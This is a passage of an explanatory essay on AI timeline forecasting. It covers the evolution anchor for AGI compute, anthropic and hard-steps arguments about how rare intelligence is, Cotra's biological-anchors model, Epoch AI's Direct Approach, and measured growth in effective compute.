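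Ege Erdil avoids the choice between neurons and atoms by starting from energy. The method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* sketches the argument, and Ahuja and Schmidt give the steps:

1. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year and radiates it back into space.
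2. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that, which raises the minimum energy per bit and removes two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
5. Real physical systems work far above the minimum energy, which removes four or five.
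6. Most of the sunlight has nothing to do with evolution, which removes another two or three.

These reductions leave between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10³⁶, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

This estimate doesn't depend on how many worms there were, and it includes information processing outside neurons. However, it is an upper limit on the operations that took place in nature, and simulating the same events on a computer might take more. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

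They also propose a lower figure, based on how efficiently a human body turns food into brain activity rather than on Landauer's principle. They assume that the average joule of sunlight supported less computation than the average joule of food that people eat. This gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the efficiency of the brain alone. Their best guesses are much lower, at around 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷.

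The method as they describe it gives a much larger number. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10¹³ FLOP for each joule the body uses. A billion years of sunlight supplies 4 × 10³³ joules, enough for 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, which is more than a million times their upper bound. Erdil's allowance for sunlight that played no part in evolution would reduce this only to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Their figure must therefore depend on some further reduction, and it isn't a safe reason to lower the ceiling.

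Another choice is where the replay should begin. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives three scenarios:

- **Recent history:** a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals would take 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP.
- **The evolution of *Homo sapiens*:** 100,000 generations of a million individuals would take 10³⁵ to 10³⁹.
- **The evolution of mammals:** a million generations of a billion individuals would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴³.

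The low ends correspond to 10²⁴ FLOP per individual, which is what a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in about 30 years. If engineers could start from something equivalent to an early human, the upper limit would fall by several orders of magnitude. But they would first have to build that starting point, and the scenarios that require less computation don't include the computation needed to find it.

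### Something to search

Even unlimited computation is no use without a set of designs to try. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify a set that a computer can search efficiently and that contains a design capable of becoming AGI. Evolution had such a set in DNA and the biological processes that grow a brain from it. Researchers who tried to imitate it might define the set so narrowly that it leaves out every design that works, or so broadly that the search might never finish.

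Trying every program, as Levin's method does, would not solve this problem. Even if running and testing each program took only one operation, 10⁴¹ operations would cover only the programs up to about 136 bits long. The evolution anchor includes evolution's operations but not the structure that let evolution avoid a blind search. Engineers would have to recreate or replace that structure.

Early attempts to evolve computer programs, a field called genetic programming, went badly. Yampolskiy quotes a review which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. According to the review, this was because a small change to computer code usually breaks the program. One research group ran its search for 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes and produced two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy thought that most of the field's improvements came from using more computing power.

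Neural networks are much easier to search, because a small change to one of their numbers usually changes the output only slightly. But they might not include an AGI. Lin lists several ways in which brains differ from the AI systems of 2020. Brains have more complicated wiring, the rules that govern their activity seem more complex, and their structure can change during life. It is unclear whether any of these differences is essential.

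A reader who disagreed with Lin described the dispute as a difference in intuitions. According to this reader, Lin thinks there is about a 50% chance that brains have some crucial design feature that researchers can't find even by imitating evolution, while Cotra would say 10%. The reader thought 5% was generous, given the history of AI. Neural networks have improved steadily since 2022, which supports the lower figures, though progress could still stop short of AGI.

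The table puts the estimates on the same scale, with all of them as total FLOP.

| Source | What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | All neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of 10²¹ worm-like animals | 10⁴¹ |
| Sempere's objection, with totals by Ahuja and Schmidt | One shared environment | 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ extra |
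| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |
| Erdil | Energy from sunlight, with Landauer's principle | 10⁴⁵ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy from sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ as published |
| Lin | The set of possible brain designs | More, but no figure |

### From computation to a date

A ceiling on computation limits the date only if someone could afford that much computation. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts the latest Nvidia chips at about 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Suppose that future chips do ten times better, at 10¹² FLOP per joule:

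10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 10¹² FLOP per joule = 10²⁹ joules

The world uses about 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year, so a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about a billion years of electricity at that rate. Capturing all the sunlight in Erdil's calculation would reduce the time to 25,000 years.

Better conventional chips can't close this gap. The same paper estimates from Landauer's principle that a 32-bit operation needs at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Chips at this minimum would still use 10²² joules, or about a century of the world's electricity. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go below the minimum, but Nvidia's chips don't use it.

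Actual training runs have also used far less computation than 10⁴¹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 16 orders of magnitude less than evolution's total. Even a run with a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4's would fall more than 12 orders of magnitude short.

Nobody expects engineers to repeat evolution in full, so the practical question is how much they can save. Applying Shulman and Bostrom's three examples of possible savings to Cotra's total, with chips at 10¹² FLOP per joule, gives very different results:

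| Orders of magnitude saved | FLOP remaining | Time at present world electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴¹ | 1 billion years |
| 5 | 10³⁶ | 10,000 years |
| 10 | 10³¹ | about 5 weeks |
| 25 | 10¹⁶ | 3 billionths of a second |

If engineers could search with five orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, the search would still be far out of reach. With ten orders of magnitude less, it would be a gigantic project that several years of growth in efficiency and electricity supply might make possible. With 25, the K computer could have finished it in one second in 2012. The K computer didn't produce AGI because nobody knew what to run on it. The date of AGI therefore depends almost entirely on how much better than evolution engineers can search, which is the same unknown the sceptic objects to.

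In Cotra's model, the date depends on assumptions about such gains, even if everyone agrees on 10⁴¹. According to Meandering Moose's summary, Cotra expected the computation available to the largest projects to grow by a factor of about 10¹³ over 30 years, including a factor of 10³·⁵ from better algorithms. On the evolution anchor alone, the probability that transformative AI would be affordable reached 50% only around 2090. It was still about 50% in 2100 because Cotra assumed that most of the gains would eventually level off.

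Existing AI offers some evidence that engineers could need far less computation than evolution used. The animals in Cotra's estimate would use as much computation in two seconds as training GPT-4 took. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that if computation alone determined ability, a system like GPT-4 should do no better than a nematode. GPT-4 can write essays and computer programs, so engineers clearly don't need as much computation as evolution did to produce those abilities.

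That doesn't mean they have become 16 orders of magnitude better at searching, because GPT-4 learned from text by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. The 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it leave out the computation that evolution's search took. Future systems can start from the same text, so engineers can save that computation too. But the saving may be smaller for abilities that people haven't written down, and the comparison with GPT-4 can't show how much smaller.

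In the discussion of Erdil's post, one critic argued that the evolution anchor should be dismissed because it had failed to predict the success of neural networks. Erdil replied that the figure was only an upper bound. Training runs had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and Erdil did not think the resulting progress was strong evidence against a requirement of around 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The critic's objection therefore counts against using the evolution anchor as a best guess, but not against using it as an upper bound.

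A ceiling can still affect a timeline. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more computation than GPT-4 but no more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and spreads the probability evenly over the 16 orders of magnitude in between. Each order of magnitude gets about 6%. If the ceiling is 10⁶⁰ instead, each gets about 3%, which halves the chance that the next few orders of magnitude will be enough. The choice between Cotra's ceiling and Meandering Moose's therefore matters, even though neither gives a date. But the even spread is the forecaster's assumption, and it affects the forecast more than the ceiling does. Someone who thinks engineers search far better than evolution would put most of the probability near the bottom of the range, and someone who shares Lin's doubts would put a good part of it above the ceiling.

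## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence is easy to find

The evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper limit only if evolution on a single planet is normally enough to produce intelligence. If evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million planets with life, engineers who repeat it once will almost certainly produce only unintelligent animals. Earth is the only planet where we have observed the outcome of evolution, and we are here to observe it only because evolution produced intelligence.

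### From evolution to engineering

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument from evolution in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.

It follows that such AI will exist before long, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops people from building it. The second premise relies on people's ability to plan, which evolution lacks. Because "before long" means within centuries, the premise is easier to accept, but the argument gives no more reason to expect such AI in 2030 than in 2200. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it by 2040, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

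Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, so he reworded the first premise as the claim that evolution did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who believes in extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise instead of the second, but the rewording gives no reason to think the critic is wrong.

In their argument about difficulty, Shulman and Bostrom break the second premise into three steps. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers. And if it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long. In their argument about computation, they replace the last two steps with a claim about computing power. Both arguments depend on the first step, in which they infer that something was likely to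 happen because it did happen.

"Not hard" here means that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the opposite case, called Hard Intelligence, it develops on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, a civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence, because planets where it failed to do so have nobody to look. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket they hear about won, whatever the odds.

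If every civilisation would observe that evolution had produced intelligence, this observation is equally likely whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so it isn't evidence for either. But some philosophers think our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more civilisations if it did.

### Two ways to reason about one's own existence

Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment, God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

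Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which here is everyone God created. Heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be there after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

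Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, you consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing a low number |
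|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

The same reasoning applies to evolution. With Self-Indication, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies in our situation. Easy evolution implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers as Hard Intelligence. Even if all the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more likely than easy evolution, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 against it. With Self-Sampling alone, and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, everyone in the class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence does not change the odds.

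Self-Indication does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually arose much sooner, fewer civilisations would appear on a planet as old as ours. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes one possible world in which civilisations like ours are relatively common and evolution has to complete five steps that each take 75 billion years on average. By a rough calculation, intelligence would evolve there on about one in 90 million planets that had five billion years available, which is rare but far more likely than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

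Many people distrust Self-Indication because it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It greatly raises the probability that we are living in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could be very numerous. And because we see no aliens, it favours the idea that civilisations are common but rarely spread through space, perhaps because most of them destroy themselves first. Supporters of Self-Indication can accept all of this, but then their confidence that intelligence is easy to find comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from the history of life.

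A drawback of Self-Sampling is that its answer depends on the reference class, which the assumption doesn't specify. If the class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who have already found themselves in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%. Similarly, if crows and octopuses count as observers, finding ourselves human is evidence that human-level intelligence is common, because if it were extremely rare, almost all observers would be animals like them. Self-Sampling also leads to the Doomsday Argument. If we replace room numbers with order of birth, being among the first hundred billion or so humans is a reason to expect that there won't be many more. Philosophers have repeatedly proposed Self-Indication to avoid that conclusion.

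There is no agreed way to choose between the two assumptions. A forecaster who won't rely on Self-Indication has to look for facts about evolution that we were not bound to observe. The evolution of echolocation in bats is one such fact, because humans could have existed without it. If echolocation evolved on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here would multiply the odds of the second possibility by 100.

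### Abilities that evolved more than once

Every civilisation will find that whatever its own intelligence required evolved at least once. Nothing guarantees that it will find the same ability evolving again in unrelated animals. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss three cases:

- **Octopuses** last shared an ancestor with humans at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and signal to one another visually.
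- **Crows and ravens** separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.
- **Elephants** separated about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror, which puts them roughly level with the great apes.

Evolution therefore produced complex learning, memory and tool use from simple nervous systems several times. If that had required extraordinary luck, we would expect it to have happened only among our own ancestors. This rules out one place where the evolution of intelligence could have needed such luck, so it is somewhat less likely to have needed it at all.

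The inference assumes that these animals' intelligence is like ours in relevant ways. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but their methods are of little use for anything else. If octopus brains work in a way that could never have led to human-level thought, the ease with which they evolved is little evidence that human-level intelligence is easy to engineer.

All these animals may also have inherited something that evolved only by luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems like ours evolved only once, before the lines separated, so that step could have been arbitrarily improbable. The ancestor may also have had less obvious features that mattered. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. Intelligence may likewise have required some obscure mechanism in the ancestor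 of octopuses and humans that was much harder to evolve than opsins.

This evidence also doesn't show that the step from the intelligence of crows or elephants to that of humans was likely, because only our line took it. The step may be very improbable, or the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have become the dominant tool-users and driven many species extinct, so a civilisation might usually have no equals on its planet even if the last step is easy.

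### The timing of hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about 4.5 billion years to appear, while he expected the Sun to shine steadily for about 10 billion. These periods are similar even though the first depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than this, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence normally takes far longer than any planet has. In that case observers appear only on very lucky planets, and they tend to appear late.

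The delay would come from hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so improbable that they would usually not happen while a planet is habitable. For example, suppose that a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and that intelligence needs two steps, one after the other. The first takes 50 billion years on average and the second takes 5,000 billion. The chance that both happen in time, and in the right order, is about

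(5 ÷ 50) × (5 ÷ 5,000) × ½ = 1 in 20,000

On the planets where both steps happen, they fall at random times across the 5 billion years, because each step had a tiny and constant chance of happening at any moment. On average, the first happens 1.7 billion years in and the second 3.3 billion years in, which leaves 1.7 billion years. Nobody on such a planet could tell from the dates that the second step is a hundred times harder than the first.

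*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the general rule that the *m*th of *n* hard steps happens, on average, after a fraction m/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Later research suggests that the Earth will be habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total, because the Sun is getting brighter. If humans appeared 80% of the way through, the best fit is four hard steps about 1.1 billion years apart, with humans as the last.

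The time left over also limits how many improbable steps there could have been. If there are n steps, the share of successful planets that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. We can therefore rule out a history in which hundreds of improbable accidents led to humans. But the timing doesn't limit how improbable each step was, so even four steps could make intelligence as rare as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

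The model treats every step as either hard or easy, and Watson admits that there is no obvious reason for evolution to divide so neatly. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* argues that this division is likely because the time a step takes and the lifetime of a planet depend on unrelated mechanisms. The two are therefore unlikely to be close, so most steps should take either far less time than the planet has or far more.

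### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and Mills and colleagues agree that the model predicts such even spacing. However, they object to inferring that a step was improbable from the fact that it happened only once.

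An evolutionary step may have happened several times and left only one surviving line. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

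The first success can also prevent a second. Once oxygen-producing bacteria had spread, they may have outcompeted any newcomers that were still evolving the same chemistry. The oxygen the bacteria released also destroyed the conditions in which life first formed.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans arrived so late because the air had too little oxygen for most of the Earth's history. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Slow changes to the planet like this could have delayed us without any step being improbable. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have caused such a delay. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it.

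Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replied that the even spacing of the steps still needs an explanation. The typical gap between steps is also about as long as the time the Earth has left, which seemed especially hard to explain. Hard steps predict this, and without them Hanson thought it could only be "a remarkable coincidence". His reply has some merit, but five dates from one planet, with wide margins of error, are weak evidence. Watson notes that the model's predictions for individual steps are also broad.

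Watson keeps the hard steps but accepts that the planet also caused delays. For instance, oxygen built up in the air only about half a billion years after the bacteria that made it evolved. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also extend Carter's model, by adding catastrophes that can undo a step.

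Astronomers may be able to test these ideas. If there were no hard steps, most planets where life begins should eventually have oxygen in their atmospheres, as long as they remain habitable. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, we will almost certainly find no other planets with oxygen produced by life. Some chemical reactions release oxygen without life, so Watson recommends also looking for methane, because the two gases together are a much stronger sign of life.

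### How much luck adds to the computation

The AI researcher John Schulman argued that even if Earth was one lucky planet among N, repeating evolution would take less than N times as much computation. Running one search for longer is much more useful than running many separate searches and picking the best, since a longer search can build on what it has already found. In the discussion of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil used Hanson's work to estimate the difference.

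1. Hanson's "grabby aliens" model estimates how far apart civilisations that expand through space arise. From this, Erdil inferred that there is about one for every 10²⁰ planets.
2. A planet like ours would then have had about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing one.
3. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing grows with the *n*th power of the time available. If *n* is 10, a planet with twice as long has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the chance.
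4. Raising the chance from 10⁻²⁰ to roughly even odds therefore takes 10^(20/n) times as long, and that many times as much computation.

Erdil took Hanson's estimate to be about ten hard steps, which gives a factor of only 100. Ahuja and Schmidt put Hanson's estimate at about six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and report the adjustment as at most six orders of magnitude. That would raise the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. They warn that the figure depends heavily on Hanson's model, and the formula shows how heavily:

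| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude added | Adjusted ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10⁶¹ |
| 2 | 10 | 10⁵¹ |
| 3 | about 7 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 6 | about 3 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 2 | 10⁴³ |

The adjustment could therefore exceed six orders of magnitude. It would be between seven and ten orders of magnitude with Watson's two or three hard steps, and it could be zero if Mills and colleagues are right that there were none. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is just as uncertain. Erdil worried that intelligence could be arbitrarily rare in an infinite universe, in which case the adjustment might have no limit.

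### Where luck would matter to engineers

Even if our past involved a great deal of luck, AGI need not be hard to build, because the luck may have gone into things that engineers don't need, such as photosynthesis or complex cells. One suggestion in the discussion of Erdil's question, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, was that they may not undercut it if all the luck was in the origin of life, since AI research has already got past anything equivalent.

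Engineers can also get out of some dead ends that would trap evolution. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the first nervous system to evolve on a planet usually spreads everywhere and leaves no room for a better design. If most first designs can't lead to human-level intelligence, few planets will produce it. Researchers can abandon a design like that and try another, although they may take a long time to recognise that it is a dead end.

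Luck would matter more if it went into the design of nervous systems. It could have gone into the neuron itself. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they could still be missing something subtle and important. Luck could also have produced whatever separates humans from apes, though the timing is some evidence against this. A hard step that became possible only 10 million years ago, with a billion habitable years still to come, would have happened this soon only about 1% of the time. Erdil argued on similar grounds that the change from apes to humans was not a hard step. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in that period, the ceiling needs no adjustment for luck.

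That argument assumes that the wait for human intelligence began with apes. Watson counts the origin of humans as a hard step because a species capable of technology could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. If the wait began that long ago, humans did not arrive suspiciously early, and their timing doesn't rule out great luck in the last step. Mills and colleagues doubt that there was a single improbable step. Tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist in other animals, and human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. The origin of human intelligence is therefore the part of our history from which engineers could learn most about how hard AGI is to find, but it is also one where the evidence from evolution is weakest.

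## Computing power AGI is assumed to need

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, the threshold that Ajeya Cotra used instead of AGI, and then when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the method as treating computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates that start from a single human brain, and only 10% to the evolution anchor.

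### Six estimates of one training run

Cotra took the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The simplest anchor multiplies this by the time a person needs to grow up and reach peak productivity, about 32 years or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this lifetime anchor by a thousand because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. The language model GPT-3, for instance, trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful abilities that evolved, such as an intuitive grasp of faces and physical objects.

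The three neural network anchors assume a model that does ten times as much computation as the brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which are the network's adjustable numbers. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, and Cotra estimated how many from experience with existing networks:

training cost = F × H × 1,700 × P⁰·⁸

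Here F is the computation the model does per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to find out whether the model did well. The horizon is very short for guessing the next word, which can be checked at once, but may be a year for a research strategy.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. If the model needs 10¹¹ FLOP per second of experience, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a horizon of one hour, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra thought this cost might explain why nobody had trained such a model.

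The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, and evolution selected among genomes rather than among all possible brains. Perhaps engineers could similarly find a compact description from which a large model can be generated. Cotra doubted that researchers could do this quickly, since it would mean cutting the number of parameters more than a millionfold.

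| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in 32 years of one brain, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
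| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | More | 10% |

The neural network anchors differ only in the horizon, which Cotra called their biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that ability evolved through selection over whole generations. This suggests a horizon of months or years. But a shorter horizon might be enough if people graded a model's early steps instead of waiting for the final result, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

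One version of the calculation assigns some share of the training to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left to tasks ten times as long, and so on. Nobody had measured that share. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%, and training takes five orders of magnitude more computing power in the first case.

Cotra did have one kind of evidence, which was that past training runs had not produced transformative AI. In 2019 DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around a million dollars. If that much computation had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved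 its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, but it barely affected the higher anchors.

### The year the curves cross

The requirements in the table are for the methods of 2020. Better algorithms lower them, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount of computation that a project can buy. For any year Y, the model adds up the anchors:

P(affordable by Y) = sum over anchors of weight × P(requirement in Y ≤ computation affordable in Y)

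For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra expected the requirement to halve every two years at first and to fall by a factor of about 1,000 in total, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $30 billion would have bought 3 × 10²⁷, which is 10,000 times less than even the reduced requirement. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, closing that gap takes 33 years, and $30 billion would buy enough in 2053.

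This estimate leaves out the growth in spending that Cotra also expected, and it treats the gains from algorithms as complete by then. It is still close to the full model's median of about 2052, because the medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight and is near the middle of the range.

### The search that the requirement leaves out

In the report, "with 2020 methods" includes whatever researchers starting in 2020 could design "given ~2-5 years of trying". The genome anchor, for example, is correct only if they could have found a suitable compact architecture in that time.

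The report's anchors estimate the computing power AGI would need, assuming that researchers find a working method within five years. If AGI needs an idea that takes twenty years to find, the anchors are wrong by definition, even if the finished system needs only 10³¹ FLOP.

Cotra put the probability that no anchor would be enough at 10%. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. One reason was that neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. Another was that hardly any experts had considered what a training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP could do, so their pessimism about AI was weak evidence that such a run would not be enough.

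Those are reasons for the 10%, but it is still a judgement about the size of the search, which the sceptic says nobody can estimate. The date is very sensitive to it. Cotra assumed that if no anchor is enough, transformative AI will not arrive this century. If a sceptic raises the 10% to 50% and leaves every measurement of chips, prices and algorithms unchanged, the forecast no longer has a median date, because the probability of arrival by 2100 can no longer reach 50%.

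### An upper limit from scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which replaces the brain with measurements of language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss is its average error per token. The scaling law for this loss, with C for the computation used in training, is:

L = E + k ÷ Cᵍ

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and k and g are constants fitted to past training runs. If E is simply the unpredictability of human writing, then L − E has a useful meaning. It is the average amount of evidence per token that helps an ideal judge tell human writing from the model's. To reach odds of R to 1, the judge needs about

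number of tokens = ln R ÷ (L − E)

As training computation grows, L − E shrinks and the judge needs a longer text. If even a whole scientific paper isn't long enough, the model's papers are practically indistinguishable from those of human scientists, so the model can do the part of the job that consists of writing papers. Solving the two equations for C gives the amount of training computation at which this should happen. Barnett and Besiroglu treat this amount as an upper limit because a model could become useful much sooner. For example, a model that writes excellent papers in a recognisable style would fail the test but still do the work.

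The computation required grows steeply with the length of the task. With the constants that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the scaling exponent g is about 0.15, so matching human performance over a text ten times as long takes roughly three million times as much computation.

The main assumption is that the curve continues far beyond the runs it was fitted to, which used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10³⁵ FLOP the fitted value of L − E is about 0.005, compared with 1.69 for E. If models of this kind levelled off even half a percent above the true unpredictability of human writing, the judge could always tell them from humans, and there would be no upper limit. A missing discovery could account for a gap that small. The method also assumes that enough human writing exists to learn from, including records of the kind of long task in question.

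The Direct Approach has a better empirical basis than the brain anchors because its curve describes actual AI systems. But it gives an upper limit on the computing power needed only if scaling up today's methods is enough to reach AGI, and measurements at 10²⁴ FLOP can't establish that it would be enough at 10³⁵.

### How fast effective compute grew

The growth rates in these models, unlike the computing requirement, can be checked within a few years. Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation to match the 2012 one, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years for most anchors, reasoning that researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow test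 but not the computation needed for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Cotra also admitted having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The comparison uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who took measured growth rates from Epoch AI. Each figure is a multiple per year:

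| | Assumed by forecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. The effect on dates is large. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching 10³⁵, a little above the medium-horizon anchor, means closing twelve orders of magnitude:

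- at 3.6 times a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, which gives 2042
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years, which gives 2032

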